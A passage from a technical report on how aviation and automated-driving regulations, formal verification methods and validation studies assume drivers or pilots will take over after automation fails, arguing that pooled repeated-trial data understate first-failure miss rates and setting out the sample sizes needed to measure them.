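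### After the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures, and then re-examine the assumptions its guidance already allowed. The problem was known by 2002, when a joint FAA and industry study cited by the NTSB found no method for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design and called for better ways to determine how people respond to failures.

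The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliner designs consider realistic pilot response times. This is a better standard than assuming an immediate response, but applying it requires finding out how long crews take to respond to a failure they have never seen.

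A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes. Its twelve topics include assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and the use of representative pilots. Using representative pilots matters as much as the other two, because a company's test pilots know the aircraft far better than most of its customers' crews do. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) is still the active guidance for autopilots, so its advice to identify the assumed crew response is older than both crashes.

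### Ten seconds and then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes use of the fact that a car, unlike an airliner in flight, can stop. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h (37 mph). Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

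The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem, and it keeps driving.
2. Within 4 seconds, it escalates the request if the driver has not responded.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, it begins a minimal risk maneuver, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
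4. The driver can take over at any point, including during the stop.

The 10 seconds is the shortest time the car must wait for the driver to take over before it stops waiting, not an estimate of how long drivers need. The provision that sets it cites no experiment. It looks reasonable as a waiting time, since all but three of the drivers given requests in the Volvo road and balloon-car experiments took back control within about 10 seconds.

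Those three would not necessarily have been in danger under this regulation, because the car must manage every situation while it is active, "including failures". For planned events, such as the end of the permitted road, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop completely before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds and another 163 meters while braking at 4 m/s², so it has to make the request at least 524 meters ahead unless it slows down during the wait. A driver who takes over avoids an inconvenient stop, but the car doesn't need the driver to avoid a crash.

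The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, has the belt fastened and is available to take over. It judges availability from at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement. A driver who falls asleep may still count as available for up to 30 seconds. A warning can then last 15 seconds before the car issues the takeover request, and the stop begins at least 10 seconds after that. The car could therefore drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometers at top speed, with nobody able to take over. This is acceptable only because the car is supposed to handle whatever comes up in that time.

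For failures that the car detects, then, the regulation relies on the driver much less than the word "takeover" suggests. The safety argument needs a second probability. If *s* is the chance that the car stops safely when the driver doesn't respond, and every driver who responds does so safely, the rate of unhandled failures is

*r* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)

Suppose that 26% of drivers fail to respond in time, as in the invented example at the start, and that the car's own stop succeeds 99% of the time. Then only 0.26% of failures go unhandled. If *s* really is that high, it hardly matters whether the experiment that measured *p* was too optimistic.

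### The newer regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader set of rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to the official notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. As of early December 2026, it was still a draft and not in force.

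In its legal overview *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the European Union to require approval under the UN regulation for cars at Level 3 and above. The United States does not adopt UN regulations automatically. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked for public comment on a parallel set of rules.

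The new rules distinguish between features that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, and features that do not. If a fallback user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle security company. The drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in at least one of the regulation's tables, but left some questions about it for later. In April 2026, experts recommended deleting an explanatory note because the working group had not fully explored how the two kinds of feature would differ in reaching that condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

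The larger change is in how a manufacturer proves that its car is safe. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the new rules rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A manufacturer that depends on a fallback user may therefore have to defend its own takeover figure instead of citing one from a regulation.

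In-service monitoring could finally show how often customers fail to respond to a takeover request and how they handle their first one. But a safety case can also rely on an average from a simulator study in which each person did ten takeovers, and an assessor who doesn't know this literature may accept it. Much will depend on the guidance for assessors, which was still a draft when the forum voted.

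### Where the margins run out

Regulators have a good answer to the charge that their takeover figures lack evidence. They add margins because human response is uncertain. The three-second wait, for example, is longer than an alert pilot needs. The FAA's autopilot guidance lists crew action as only one of five ways to contain a failure, alongside automatic detection, fault isolation, redundancy and limits on how far the autopilot can move the controls. Its general guidance lets manufacturers assume a correct response partly on condition that they design the controls and warnings to minimize errors. A Level 3 car under Regulation 157 monitors the driver, escalates its takeover request and stops if the driver doesn't respond. With enough of these margins and safeguards, a safety argument doesn't need a precise value for *p*.

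However, most of these measures work only after someone or something has noticed the failure. A three-second allowance after recognition doesn't help a pilot who hasn't recognized anything, or who has recognized the wrong problem because other alerts were more prominent. Regulation 157 requires the car to recognize every situation in which it has to hand back control, but a car can still fail to do so. If its sensors miss a stopped vehicle and no other system catches it, the car neither requests a takeover nor stops automatically. The driver may be legitimately reading at the time, so *p* is close to zero whatever the takeover experiments found.

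Even when the car detects its failure, the 10 seconds may not apply. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may start stopping immediately. Because it may then no longer meet all the requirements, the regulation requires only that it aim for a safe handover. The driver may matter most in these cases, and has the least notice. Such failures are also very rare, so nearly every driver who faced one would be experiencing a first failure.

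Another gap is that the automatic stop protects a driver who does nothing but may not protect one who responds badly. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves can switch off the system, leaving emergency functions such as automatic braking but nothing that keeps steering the car. Gold's and Pipkorn's experiments showed that drivers can resume control promptly and still handle the car roughly or watch the road less than usual. In the formula with *s*, these drivers would count as successes.

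The fallback stop also moves some of the risk to other people. A car that cannot reach the shoulder may stop in its own lane with its hazard lights flashing. The driver behind then faces a stationary vehicle on a highway, like the Honda in San Antonio. If that driver's partial automation doesn't respond to stationary vehicles, it will fail without warning.

Takeover assumptions matter most in partial automation, because the driver is the main backup by design. The separate UN rules for driver assistance, published by EUR-Lex, require that the system not harm road safety but leave responsibility for driving with the driver. The European Transport Safety Council objects to allowing hands-free systems on these terms. In its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the council's automation specialist Frank Mütze criticizes asking people to monitor a complex machine for long periods and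 then intervene in a split second. Manufacturers can reply that many drivers do intervene in time and that these cars also monitor the driver, but a camera that checks where the driver is looking would not have flagged the Volvo drivers who hit an object while looking at it.

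## Takeover assumptions in formally verified designs

Some engineers go beyond testing a design and prove mathematically that it is safe. If the design relies on a person as its backup, the proof needs an assumption about how often that person takes over in time. If that assumption comes from an experiment in which each participant took over several times, the design can be more dangerous than the proof allows, even if every step of the proof is correct.

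### What a proof of safety covers

In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of a system and a specification, which states precisely what the system must do. Software then checks that the model meets the specification in every situation the model allows. The resulting proof covers far more situations than testing, which covers only those somebody tried, but it doesn't apply to anything the model leaves out.

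When people are involved, much of what happens depends on chance, so engineers often represent the system with a Markov chain, which lists the states the system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the chain is to reach a bad state. The specification might be that the probability of a car leaving the road on a given bend is below 1%.

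Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees of this kind. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world around it
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

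The probability of a successful takeover belongs in the world model because it is a claim about what people do. An engineer can change it from 95% to 98% without changing the car's software or the specification. The verifier works equally well with either number, so verification cannot show which one is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a world model may be wrong, but reply that every method of making a system safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage. Boeing never had to write down how often pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS fault, which made its assumption harder to challenge.

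They are less hopeful about modeling people, and doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both understandable and highly accurate. In their example of people changing their behavior after a safety assessment, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if other motorists get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

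### Where the driver models come from

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) presents an early verified driver model, based on people driving by hand in a simulator. Several people drove four courses while a camera recorded their posture and a phone app prompted them to answer calls and texts. The researchers grouped similar moments by the road ahead and the driver's posture, then counted how often the car in each group stayed in its lane, changed lanes or drifted off the road within the next 1.2 seconds. These frequencies became the probabilities in a Markov chain for a road with a right turn and then a left.

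Sadigh and colleagues used a model checker to calculate, for example, the probability that a distracted driver would leave the road. An obstacle in the lane raised that probability for all three drivers whose results they reported. Nobody in the experiment took over from automation, so it provides no takeover figure. Its treatment of uncertainty is more useful. Treating the measured probabilities as exact gave noticeably lower risks than allowing for error in them, and the researchers thought those lower risks might be too optimistic.

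*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) presents a controller for Level 3 cars, in which the driver may have to take over. The controller issues alerts or slows the car when the driver's attention drifts. The paper's world model has three levels of attentiveness, two alerts and two speeds, with a rate at which drivers move between levels for each combination of alerts and speed. Even this small model allows more than 10¹⁴ controllers. A search program looked for those with the best trade-offs between risk, nuisance to the driver and progress over a four-hour drive, using a model checker to calculate all three.

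The controller's speed is easy to establish from its code, but the paper concedes that the driver's rates are "much more difficult to determine". It lists published studies, controlled experiments and recordings from cars in service as possible sources, but does not say where the rates in its worked example came from. A poor estimate would do limited harm in this design, because the car can stop itself if the driver doesn't respond. Calinescu and colleagues hope to extend the approach to Level 2 cars, which may have no such protection.

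The controller assesses attentiveness using *DeepTake* (2020), a neural network that predicts whether, how soon and how well a driver would take over. Its inputs include eye movements, heart rate and the driver's current activity. Its data came from a study of 20 people aged 18 to 30, 17 of whom provided usable data. None had used an automated vehicle before. They spent about an hour at a desktop simulator with a 30-inch monitor. Beforehand, they were told that the car would sometimes ask them to take over and sometimes fail to ask.

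Each of the 17 participants went through 45 events. The car correctly requested a takeover in 18, failed silently in 9, and gave a false alarm in 18. Each person therefore met 27 failures, only one of which could be the first, so first failures made up 17 of the 459 failures, or less than 4%.

Calinescu and colleagues cite *DeepTake*'s 96% accuracy in predicting whether a driver would take over. *DeepTake* split its data at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The test set would include only two or three first failures, and the network would already have trained on other events from the same people. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would predict a new owner's first takeover.

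A more recent design used no human data directly. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) began with ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thought that moves through perception, decision and action in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm fed the simulated driver many sequences of inputs and built a much simpler model that responded in the same way. The researchers then treated driving as a game in which the automation has to keep the car safe whatever the modeled driver does. The software finds a winning strategy if one exists, and that strategy is safe by construction.

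This method needs no value for *p*. Its assumption about takeover is the set of behaviors included in the driver model. If the model includes no driver who looks straight at an obstacle and does nothing, the automation doesn't have to cope with one. Hajnorouzi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds if the human behaves as the model does. They propose running each finished design against the full ACT-R simulation and correcting the simpler model when something goes wrong, though they had not yet applied the correction step. This check could catch mistakes in the simplification, but not in ACT-R itself. Researchers have tested ACT-R against human behavior in many tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but responding to a first automation failure is an unusual task.

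*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes models from other fields that draw on other sources. One is a model of insulin pump users built from a clinical dataset, and another is a model of pharmacy procedures with human error rates based on experts' judgments. Experts could estimate error rates at first failures separately if asked.

The two driver models built as Markov chains also have a structural limitation. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which models drivers' preferences this way, explains that the next state of a Markov chain depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there. In the model by Calinescu and colleagues, a driver's state includes attentiveness, alerts and speed, but no record of earlier failures. The model therefore can't distinguish an inattentive driver who has never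 seen the car fail from one who saw it fail last week. A model like this can't represent a first-failure effect, however good its data are.

### How a pooled figure passes an unsafe design

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A car's automation fails once per 100,000 hours. Drivers fail to take over in time at 5% of first failures and 1% of later ones. Researchers run a simulator experiment in which each participant meets six failures, and they average the results:

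(0.05 + 5 × 0.01) / 6 = 0.0167

Engineers put this figure into their world model. The specification is that nobody handles a failure at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in five million hours. The verifier multiplies the failure rate by the miss rate:

10⁻⁵ × 0.0167 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The design meets the specification. With the miss rate for first failures, the result would have been

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

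which is two and a half times the limit.

Whether the design passes depends on how many failures each participant faced. With three failures each, the pooled miss rate would be 2.3% and the design would fail, but with five it would be 1.8% and the design would pass. The researchers may have chosen six only to get more data from each session.

Which miss rate is closer to the truth depends on the share of failures on the road that are somebody's first. The formula for that share in the opening example follows from four steps, where *r* is the constant rate at which failures strike at random and *T* is each driver's hours of use:

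1. The average driver meets *rT* failures.
2. The probability of meeting none is e^(−*rT*), so the probability of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−*rT*).
3. Everyone who meets any failures has exactly one first failure, so 1 − e^(−*rT*) is also the average number of first failures per driver.
4. Dividing first failures by all failures gives the share that are first ones:

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

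If each driver uses the car's automation for 4,000 hours, or about 13 years at 300 hours a year, *rT* is 0.04 and the share is 98%. Weighting the two miss rates by that share gives 4.9%, so the true hazard is 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The pooled figure would be right only for drivers who experienced about six failures each, as the participants did. To produce six failures in 4,000 hours, a car would have to fail about every 670 hours, and it would then exceed the limit by a factor of more than 100.

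The formula assumes that failures are spread evenly over drivers, which may not be true on the road. If the automation fails every day at the same badly marked exit, the commuters who use that exit will soon have experienced many later failures and few first ones. Large differences in how much people use the system also lower the share of first failures. But drivers may handle a failure like a first one if they never noticed the earlier ones or if it is of a new kind, which would raise the effective share.

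### The effect of better automation

The share of first failures rises as the automation improves. With the same miss rates and 4,000 hours of use, the results are:

| Hours between failures | Share that are first failures | True miss rate | Hazard per hour, pooled figure | True hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 2.0% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 82% | 4.3% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
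| 100,000 | 98% | 4.9% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 5.0% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, from one per 1,000 hours to one per 100,000, lowers the hazard only about fortyfold. The pooled figure is nearly right for the worst car in the table but about three times too low for the best ones, so it is least accurate for the cars that are good enough to be worth verifying.

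The same problem affects a common way of reasoning about backups, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Engineers combine redundant parts so that if two parts each fail at most once in *n* times, and they fail independently, both fail at most once in *n*² times. Two different sensors may come close to independence, but a driver is a poorer fit because the driver's chance of failing depends on how rarely the automation has failed before. The table may understate this dependence, since it keeps the first-failure miss rate at 5% throughout, whereas Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitor more reliable systems less well.

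### Intervals and worst cases

One possible fix is to give the verifier a range for the miss rate and have it use the worst value. Sadigh and colleagues did this in two ways. In the simpler one, a confidence level of 95% widens each measured probability up and down by 5% of its own value. The pooled miss rate of 1.67% becomes a range from 1.58% to 1.75%. The worst case is then 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the unsafe design still passes.

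A standard confidence interval has the same problem because it also centers on the pooled figure. Suppose 200 participants each face six failures and together miss 20 of the 1,200. If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 2.6%, and the design fails when checked at the upper end. With 2,000 participants and the same miss rate, the interval narrows to roughly 1.5% to 1.9%, and the design passes. The larger experiment makes an unsafe design look safer because it measures the wrong average more precisely.

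The range of miss rates has to cover the difference between first and later failures as well as sampling error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people as a set of possible behaviors, without assigning a probability to each, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for every behavior in the set. If the set includes drivers who miss between 1% and 5% of failures, the example design fails verification. It would pass only if its automation failed no more than once per 250,000 hours.

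If the set includes a driver who never responds, the hazard rate equals the automation's failure rate, which is fifty times the limit. The design can then pass only if the car brings itself to a safe stop in at least 98% of failures. Including this driver is the strongest of the repairs because the result no longer depends on a takeover figure, but it doesn't help with silent failures.

A worst-case figure also depends on the evidence behind it. If the 5% came from people who had been warned to expect a failure, the true figure could be far higher. Pilots in the pooled simulator studies missed nearly half of first events.

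Engineers who find the worst case too pessimistic can weight the two figures by how likely each is to be the right one. In the example, a 10% chance that the right miss rate is 5% is enough to bring the expected hazard up to the limit:

0.9 × (1.67 × 10⁻⁷) + 0.1 × (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

With 98% of failures being first ones, it would be hard to justify a chance as low as 10%.

### Separate states for experienced drivers

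The world model can also record whether the driver has met a failure before. Every driver starts in an inexperienced state, with a miss rate of 5%, and moves to an experienced state, with a miss rate of 1%, after one failure. After *t* hours of use, the average hazard per hour is

*r* × (0.01 + 0.04 × e^(−*rt*))

This value begins at 5 × 10⁻⁷. After 4,000 hours it has fallen only to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, because 96% of drivers still haven't experienced a failure. It would reach the limit after about 139,000 hours, which is more than 460 years at 300 hours a year, so the verifier would correctly reject the design.

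The extra state adds little computation. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019), which reduced an ACT-R driver to a Markov chain, describes how the number of states grows exponentially with a model's detail until verification becomes impractical. But recording one yes-or-no fact about each driver only doubles the number of states.

Finding numbers for the new transitions is harder. If experience fades, the model needs a transition back to the inexperienced state. Suppose experience fades after 100 hours of use on average, and failures are 100,000 hours apart. Then only about 0.1% of drivers would be in the experienced state at any moment, and the first-failure figure would apply to almost everyone.

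A manufacturer might propose training buyers so that they start out experienced. If the model has separate states for inexperienced and experienced drivers, engineers can calculate what the training would have to achieve. Even if one session lowered the miss rate to 1%, its effect would have to last about 6,600 hours on average for the design to meet the limit over 4,000 hours of use. That is 22 years of driving at 300 hours a year. If the training works mainly through expectancy, the effect of a single session is unlikely to last that long.

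### Checking the assumption in service

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle with monitors that check, while it is driving, whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the vehicle takes backup action. For takeovers, this could mean checking whether the driver is ready at that moment, or whether the miss rate in the model matches that of the whole fleet.

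*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that could do the first job. A neural network predicts a range for a future value, and the monitor compares both ends with a safety limit. The main example is blood sugar, which should stay above 70 mg/dL. A predicted range of 60 to 80 gives margins of −10 and +10, so the patient may or may not be in danger. A range of 40 to 65 gives −30 and −5, which is a violation even in the best case. The controller then reduces the insulin dose, by more when the worst case is more severe. The method improved safety in simulations of diabetes and semi-autonomous driving.

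A car might apply the same idea to takeover time. If the driver has to act within 8 seconds and the predicted range is 3 to 11 seconds, the margins are −3 and +5 seconds. The car could slow down or alert the driver before anything failed. But if the network had learned from later takeovers, the predicted range would probably be too low for a first one. A driver's readiness is also hard to observe, as the crashes on the Volvo test track showed.

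Calinescu and colleagues propose updating the driver's rates from data collected in service, either across a fleet or for each driver. Updating for each driver could work for attentiveness, which changes many times on every trip, but it can't work for the miss rate at a failure, because the average driver in the example meets 0.04 failures in 4,000 hours.

Only a large fleet produces enough data to check the rate of missed takeovers quickly. If 10,000 cars each run for 300 hours a year, they have 30 failures a year in total. The pooled figure implies 0.5 missed takeovers a year and the true rate implies 1.5, so telling them apart could take many years. With a million cars, the numbers are 50 and about 150, and the manufacturer could see the difference within months. By the end of the first year, however, drivers would have missed about 100 more takeovers than the verified design allowed for.

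The manufacturer would also have to know about every failure, including the silent ones, because crash records alone don't give a miss rate to compare with the one in the world model.

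## Measuring first-failure performance for a safety argument

A manufacturer can learn from its fleet how often drivers miss a first failure, but only after selling the cars. To get a figure earlier, it needs an experiment in which each participant experiences a single unannounced failure after plenty of uneventful driving, much as a customer would. Such an experiment needs hundreds of participants to support even a modest claim.

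### One surprise per person

Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a test-track study that comes close to measuring first-failure performance for a safety argument. Twenty people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot on, and 19 others drove the same car by hand. They all followed a lead car around the track for about half an hour at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). An assistant then moved a crash target from a tent into the lane, and the lead car swerved around it at the last second. Autopilot made no takeover request, and emergency braking alone could not prevent a collision. Three of the Autopilot drivers hit the target and none of the manual drivers did, although with groups this small the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .079).

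The manual drivers show that people can handle the hazard. Many slowed down as soon as the target came into view, well before the lead car swerved. The Autopilot drivers mostly waited, even though they had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

Staging only one failure per person takes a lot of staff and time. Each of Wiggerich's results took three experimenters and about 35 minutes of driving. Researchers can get more from each session by staging more failures after the first. These can't affect the first result, and they show how often the same people miss later failures.

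The experiment should use a failure that the real car could have. De Winter and colleagues recommend working with manufacturers and using scenarios that automated vehicles have encountered in field tests. They also want researchers who combine a takeover request with a short time budget to explain what sensors would make that combination realistic. For example, a car's map can include roadworks, so a time budget of 20 seconds or more may be more realistic than one of 7 seconds.

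In most studies, participants have too little prior experience with the system. Wiggerich's participants had never used this kind of assistance and had only half an hour to get used to it. Hock, Kraus and colleagues, in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, point out that most simulator studies capture people's initial reaction to a system, which differs from how they would behave after using it every day. Researchers could lend people a car for several weeks, but ten hours of driving for each of 300 people adds up to 3,000 hours. They could recruit owners instead, but some owners will already have had a first failure, and neither interviews nor the car's logs will reliably reveal silent failures.

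A cover story has to give participants a plausible reason for the drive. Wiggerich's participants believed they were assessing a new car's use and comfort. After the drive, researchers should ask participants whether they suspected its real purpose. They should decide before the experiment how to handle data from those who did, because if they decide after seeing the results, they may be tempted to exclude participants whose data weaken the findings.

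Deciding what to tell participants about the automation is harder. Hock and colleagues recommend explaining all the system's limits and what the driver must do at each one, so that participants don't fill the gaps with guesses. But most buyers never get such a lesson. For a safety argument, participants should get the same information as buyers, which for Wiggerich's Autopilot drivers was mainly an excerpt from the manual. Hock and colleagues let researchers decide whether to demonstrate a failure beforehand. A study of first failures shouldn't include a demonstration, because it would forewarn participants.

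The participants should also resemble the people who will use the car. Hock and colleagues warn that laboratories mostly recruit students and that the wording of an advertisement matters. Someone who signs up to try automated driving may be unwilling to switch it off. Wiggerich advertised in newspapers and on social media and got drivers aged 19 to 68. However, a broad sample costs more to recruit and gives little information about any one group. To make a separate claim about drivers over 70, researchers would need a full-sized sample of them.

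Simulators let researchers test crashes and high speeds safely, but they make some participants sick. Research cited by Hock and colleagues found that 5% to 30% of participants may be unable to finish, so researchers might need to recruit 316 to 429 people to get 300 results. Dropouts could also bias the result. Looking away from the road seems to make the sickness worse, so the people who leave may be the ones most likely to miss the failure.

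The main outcome should be the number of people who crash or never respond. One of Wiggerich's three pass criteria was that the group's average minimum time to collision should be more than 1 second. The Autopilot drivers passed with an average of 1.26 seconds, although half of them had minimums below 1 second. Without one driver, whose minimum was 6.3 seconds, the average would have been just under 1 second. Average times are still worth reporting as a secondary outcome, because they can reveal differences that a count of crashes would miss in a small sample.

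### How many people it takes

If each driver misses a first failure with probability *q*, the chance that none of *n* drivers miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 20 participants misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 13.9%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, 20 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For large samples without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants.

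Wickens and colleagues note that even a well-designed aviation study may have only 8 to 10 pilots, which is often sufficient to evaluate routine performance but not responses to unexpected events. If none of ten pilots misses the event, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still 26%.

The following table gives the number of participants needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a given value:

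| Miss rate to rule out | If nobody misses | If one person misses | If two people miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Repeating the failure with the same people doesn't reduce these numbers. If 20 people each handle 15 failures, the bound for first failures is still 13.9%, not the 1% that 300 successes might suggest.

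The numbers in the table are also minimums, because a good system can fail the test through bad luck. The hypothetical design in the discussion of formal verification needed a miss rate of at most 2%, and showing this takes 149 participants without a miss. If the true miss rate were 1%, half the allowed rate, the chance that all 149 succeed would be only 22%. For an 80% chance of passing, the study would need nearly 1,000 participants, of whom up to 12 could miss.

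### The 20-person test

Car makers often work with a much smaller sample. The usual rule of 20 participants comes from RESPONSE 3, an industry project that the European Commission helped fund and which delivered a code of practice for driver assistance in 2006. ACEA, the car makers' association, later released a revised version, the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009). It lists three ways to give final proof of controllability, meaning that drivers can keep a situation under control: a test with ordinary drivers, a review by an expert panel, or a recommendation from the development team.

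*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a paper from BMW, explains that the test is passed if all 20 participants control the situation, and that the developer may then infer that at least 85% of drivers can. The inference is sound, and the paper calculates that 19 participants would be enough. But passing the test supports a *p* of only about 0.85 in a safety argument, which leaves up to 15% of failures unhandled. That may be acceptable if the failure is very rare or does little harm.

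The test is also imprecise. A system that 5% of drivers mishandle would pass it 36% of the time. The BMW paper warns against adding ten more people when the first 20 include a failure, even though one failure among 30 participants would support the same claim if the researchers had planned for 30. Allowing the developer to add ten people after one failure raises the chance that a system 15% of drivers mishandle will pass from 3.9% to 6.6%.

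The paper recommends 59 participants, because up to four of them can then fail without invalidating the claim of 85%. Some people fail for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as misunderstanding an interview question, and the researchers can't always justify excluding them. The paper also calls studies with more than 100 participants "impossible to conduct" and suggests expert assessments for higher levels of controllability. Such studies are better described as expensive, since Sanchez tested 140 people in a laboratory driving task as a doctoral student, and a company that plans to sell a million cars has a larger budget.

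Experts may not be a good substitute for ordinary participants. Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared the judgments of the two groups in a simulator in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* and found no advantage for the experts. This was one sample of experts, and others might do better. Still, a manufacturer that relies on an expert panel to support a 99% success rate should show that such panels have been right before.

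Wiggerich applied the 20-person rule to the Autopilot drivers, and the system did not pass because three of them hit the target. By the same arithmetic, that result would be compatible with a crash rate as high as 34%. Those drivers had no warning of the failure. If 20 drivers who expected a failure all succeeded, the system would pass, but the result would support a claim only about drivers who expect a failure.

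Newer guidance includes some of the right questions. The European car makers' research council, EUCAR (2022), asks developers in its code of practice for automated driving whether they have considered how drivers' behavior adapts to the system's limits over time. It also asks them to look for misuse and loss of skill after production begins, a period the 2009 code leaves out. But these are checklist questions, and a developer can still base the final approval on expert assessments alone.

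### Making do with other data

Researchers who can't recruit hundreds of people may try to estimate first-failure performance from data they already have. Every such estimate relies on an assumption in place of the missing observations.

The simplest way to estimate the miss rate at a first failure is to multiply the miss rate from repeated failures by a ratio of first to later misses. In the simulator studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed first events 1.7 times as often as later ones. The ratio was 2.2 for events outside the window and 1.0 for events in the cockpit. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice 4.5 times as often as those who had. A later miss rate of 2% therefore gives a first-failure estimate of 2% to 9%, depending on which ratio the analyst uses.

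Even with a single set of data, the answer depends on how the analyst applies the correction. Here is what the pooled pilot data imply for a system with a later miss rate of 2%:

| What the analyst assumes stays the same | Estimated miss rate at the first failure |
|---|---|
| The ratio of the miss rates | about 3% |
| The ratio of the odds of missing | about 4% |
| The difference between the miss rates | about 21% |

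The data don't show which assumption is right for a different task with a much lower miss rate. A ratio is safest to borrow when it comes from the same system and the same kind of failure, but researchers who have measured the ratio under those conditions don't need to borrow one.

A statistical model can make better use of repeated trials by separating the effect of trial number from differences between people. A common form is

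log-odds of a miss = *a* + *b* × first + *u*

Here "first" is 1 for a person's first failure and 0 otherwise, and *u* is how far that person differs from the typical driver. The model allows for the fact that 15 results from one person provide less information than one result from each of 15 people. But it still has to estimate *b* from first failures, and there may be few of them. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, for example, only 20 of the 3,840 trials could have been a driver's first failure. An analyst could instead assume that people learn along a smooth curve, as Gold did for takeover time, and extend the curve back to the first trial. This assumes that the step from having seen no failures to having seen one is like every later step.

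A safety argument needs the average miss rate over all drivers, but setting *u* to zero gives the miss rate of a typical driver. If the typical driver misses 2% of first failures and *u* has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average is about 4.8%, because the worst drivers raise it more than the best ones lower it.

Attention models such as N-SEEV avoid the need for repeated trials, but the analyst has to choose an expectancy value for a failure the operator has never seen. N-SEEV also treats an event as noticed once the eyes reach it, so it would not predict the failures of Wiggerich's drivers who were looking at the road but did not act. Wickens and colleagues found that only 118 of 281 efforts to model pilots (42%) included any validation. None of the 17 efforts to model pilot error in their review had a true quantitative test, though they cite N-SEEV's test against pilots' miss rates as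 a success. They explain that errors are usually too rare to give a model a stable target. Validating a model of first failures therefore requires the same data that the model was meant to replace. Attention models are more useful for comparing two display designs than for estimating *p*.

The remaining option is to start with an estimate from an experiment and update it as failures occur in service. Manufacturers following EUCAR's code would record malfunctions and whether the driver or the automation was in control before an incident. These records would supply part of the data but would omit silent failures that ended harmlessly.

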